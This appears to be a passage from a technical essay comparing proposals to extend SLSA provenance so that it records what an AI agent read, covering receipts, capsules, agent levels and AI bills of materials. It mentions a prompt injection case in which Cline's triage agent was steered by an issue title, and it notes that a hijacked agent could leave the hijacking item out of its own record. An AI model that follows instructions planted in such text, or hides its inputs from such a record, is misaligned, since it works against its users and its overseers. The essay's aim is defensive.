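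SLSA's provenance format could hold this record without change. Each entry in its list of dependencies can have an address, a digest and free-form annotations, and the annotations could hold the author, the endorser and the level. The gate would have to write and sign the entries itself, since a hijacked agent could omit the item that hijacked it. The record would identify the finished notes by their hash, and a reader could check the lowest level among the items the gate admitted.

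SLSA advises that ignoring an added field shouldn't turn a refusal into an approval. A refusal label would go against this advice, because software that didn't recognise the label would admit the item. Recording the final level as well as the labels avoids the problem, provided the software refuses any item without a level.

Lee's issue can satisfy the rule and still be inaccurate. If Lee exaggerated the bug and Ben endorsed the issue anyway, the agent may repeat the exaggeration in the release notes. Someone still has to read the notes before the project publishes them.

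### What existing proposals would record

Several people have proposed extending provenance to agents, but most proposals cover an agent's components or actions. In issue 1594 on SLSA's tracker, razashariff suggests four levels for agent deployments. Level 0 means nobody knows where the agent came from. Level 1 requires signed agent code and hashed tool definitions. Level 2 adds a signed record of the agent's build, with each tool pinned to a hash. Level 3 requires provenance at SLSA level 3 for the code, tools, model and configuration.

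These levels would help against tampered plugins and altered permissions. They wouldn't have protected Cline's triage agent, because the danger came from an issue's title. An agent could reach level 3 and still follow a stranger's instructions. razashariff also cites a security cheat sheet for MCP from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The cited section covers pinning tool definitions by hash, so it also concerns the agent's components.

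Another draft defines how SLSA provenance could describe a commit that an AI agent made. It records the agent's model, tools and sandbox policy, and the network, file and process activity that a monitor observed. In April, *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern* (tomjwxf, 2026) proposed linking this provenance to separate "decision receipts", and the draft's author adopted the pattern. A supervisor program outside the agent signs the receipts with a key that the agent can't reach. The platform's signature covers only the link, so neither signer has to vouch for the other's claims. A read gate's record could use the same arrangement. The activity log alone isn't enough, because it can show that an agent contacted GitHub but not whose comment it fetched.

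Microsoft's *Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts* is a tutorial for a package that signs a receipt for every tool call and links the receipts by hash, so that a checker can detect insertions and deletions. The package can also produce SLSA provenance. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes receipts that record the tool's name, the decision, the trust tier and the time, but deliberately omit prompts and raw request data. This protects confidential material, but an investigator couldn't learn from the receipt what the agent had read before it acted.

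*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), from the company Glyphzero, is a closer match. It combines three records: what the agent did, whether it had permission, and why it believed it should act. The document is an IETF working draft that has no official standing and expires in January 2027. For the third record, a companion draft labels everything that enters the agent's memory by the kind of source and quarantines whatever doesn't reflect the user's intent. If an agent made a permitted payment because of a quarantined tool response, an ordinary action log would show a normal payment, but the combined record could reveal the quarantined source.

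The check depends on knowing which memories influenced the decision, which Cai and colleagues showed is hard to establish for a language model. A checker could treat everything the agent had read as an influence, but this would bring back label creep. The labels may also be too coarse for a pipeline, where a maintainer's comment and a stranger's both arrive as tool responses. Most of the checking happens after the agent has acted, and a basic checker ignores the added fields. Rampalli warns that a reference to evidence proves nothing until somebody checks the evidence.

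The draft's privacy advice also applies to read records. A list of sources can reveal what an agent was working on, such as a security flaw that the project hasn't announced. Hashing the text doesn't always hide it, because an attacker can guess a short comment, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Rampalli recommends adding random data before hashing, or storing only a reference.

The TODO Group has discussed an "AI bill of materials", which would record the model, the instructions and the human review behind a piece of AI-assisted work. The group says its scope and even its terminology are still open questions. OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, produces an AI bill of materials. It runs machine-checkable tests, requires a set number of human approvals and signs the result. Its instruction file is under version control, so maintainers can review changes to it.

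| Proposal | From a vendor? | Agent's components | Agent's actions | Text the agent read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent levels (razashariff) | Not stated | Yes | No | No |
| Agent commit provenance with receipts (tomjwxf) | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Partly, through observed activity |
| Microsoft's receipts | Yes | No | Yes | Not its main purpose |
| *Acta Signed Receipts* | Not stated | No | Yes | No, omits prompts |
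| Capsule binding (Rampalli) | Yes, Glyphzero | No | Yes | Partly, by kind of source |
| AI bill of materials (TODO Group) | No, though OpenFab is one implementation | Yes | Yes | Instructions only |

SLSA's maintainers are working on two new tracks. According to SLSA's *Current activities*, the Build Environment track would help detect tampering with the machines that run builds. The Dependency track introduces a new kind of evidence called "Dependency Ingestion Provenance". As the name suggests, it covers what a consumer takes in, unlike build provenance, which covers a producer's output. It is therefore the most natural place in SLSA to record what an agent read, but a dependency in SLSA is a package, so someone would have to extend the idea to issues and comments.
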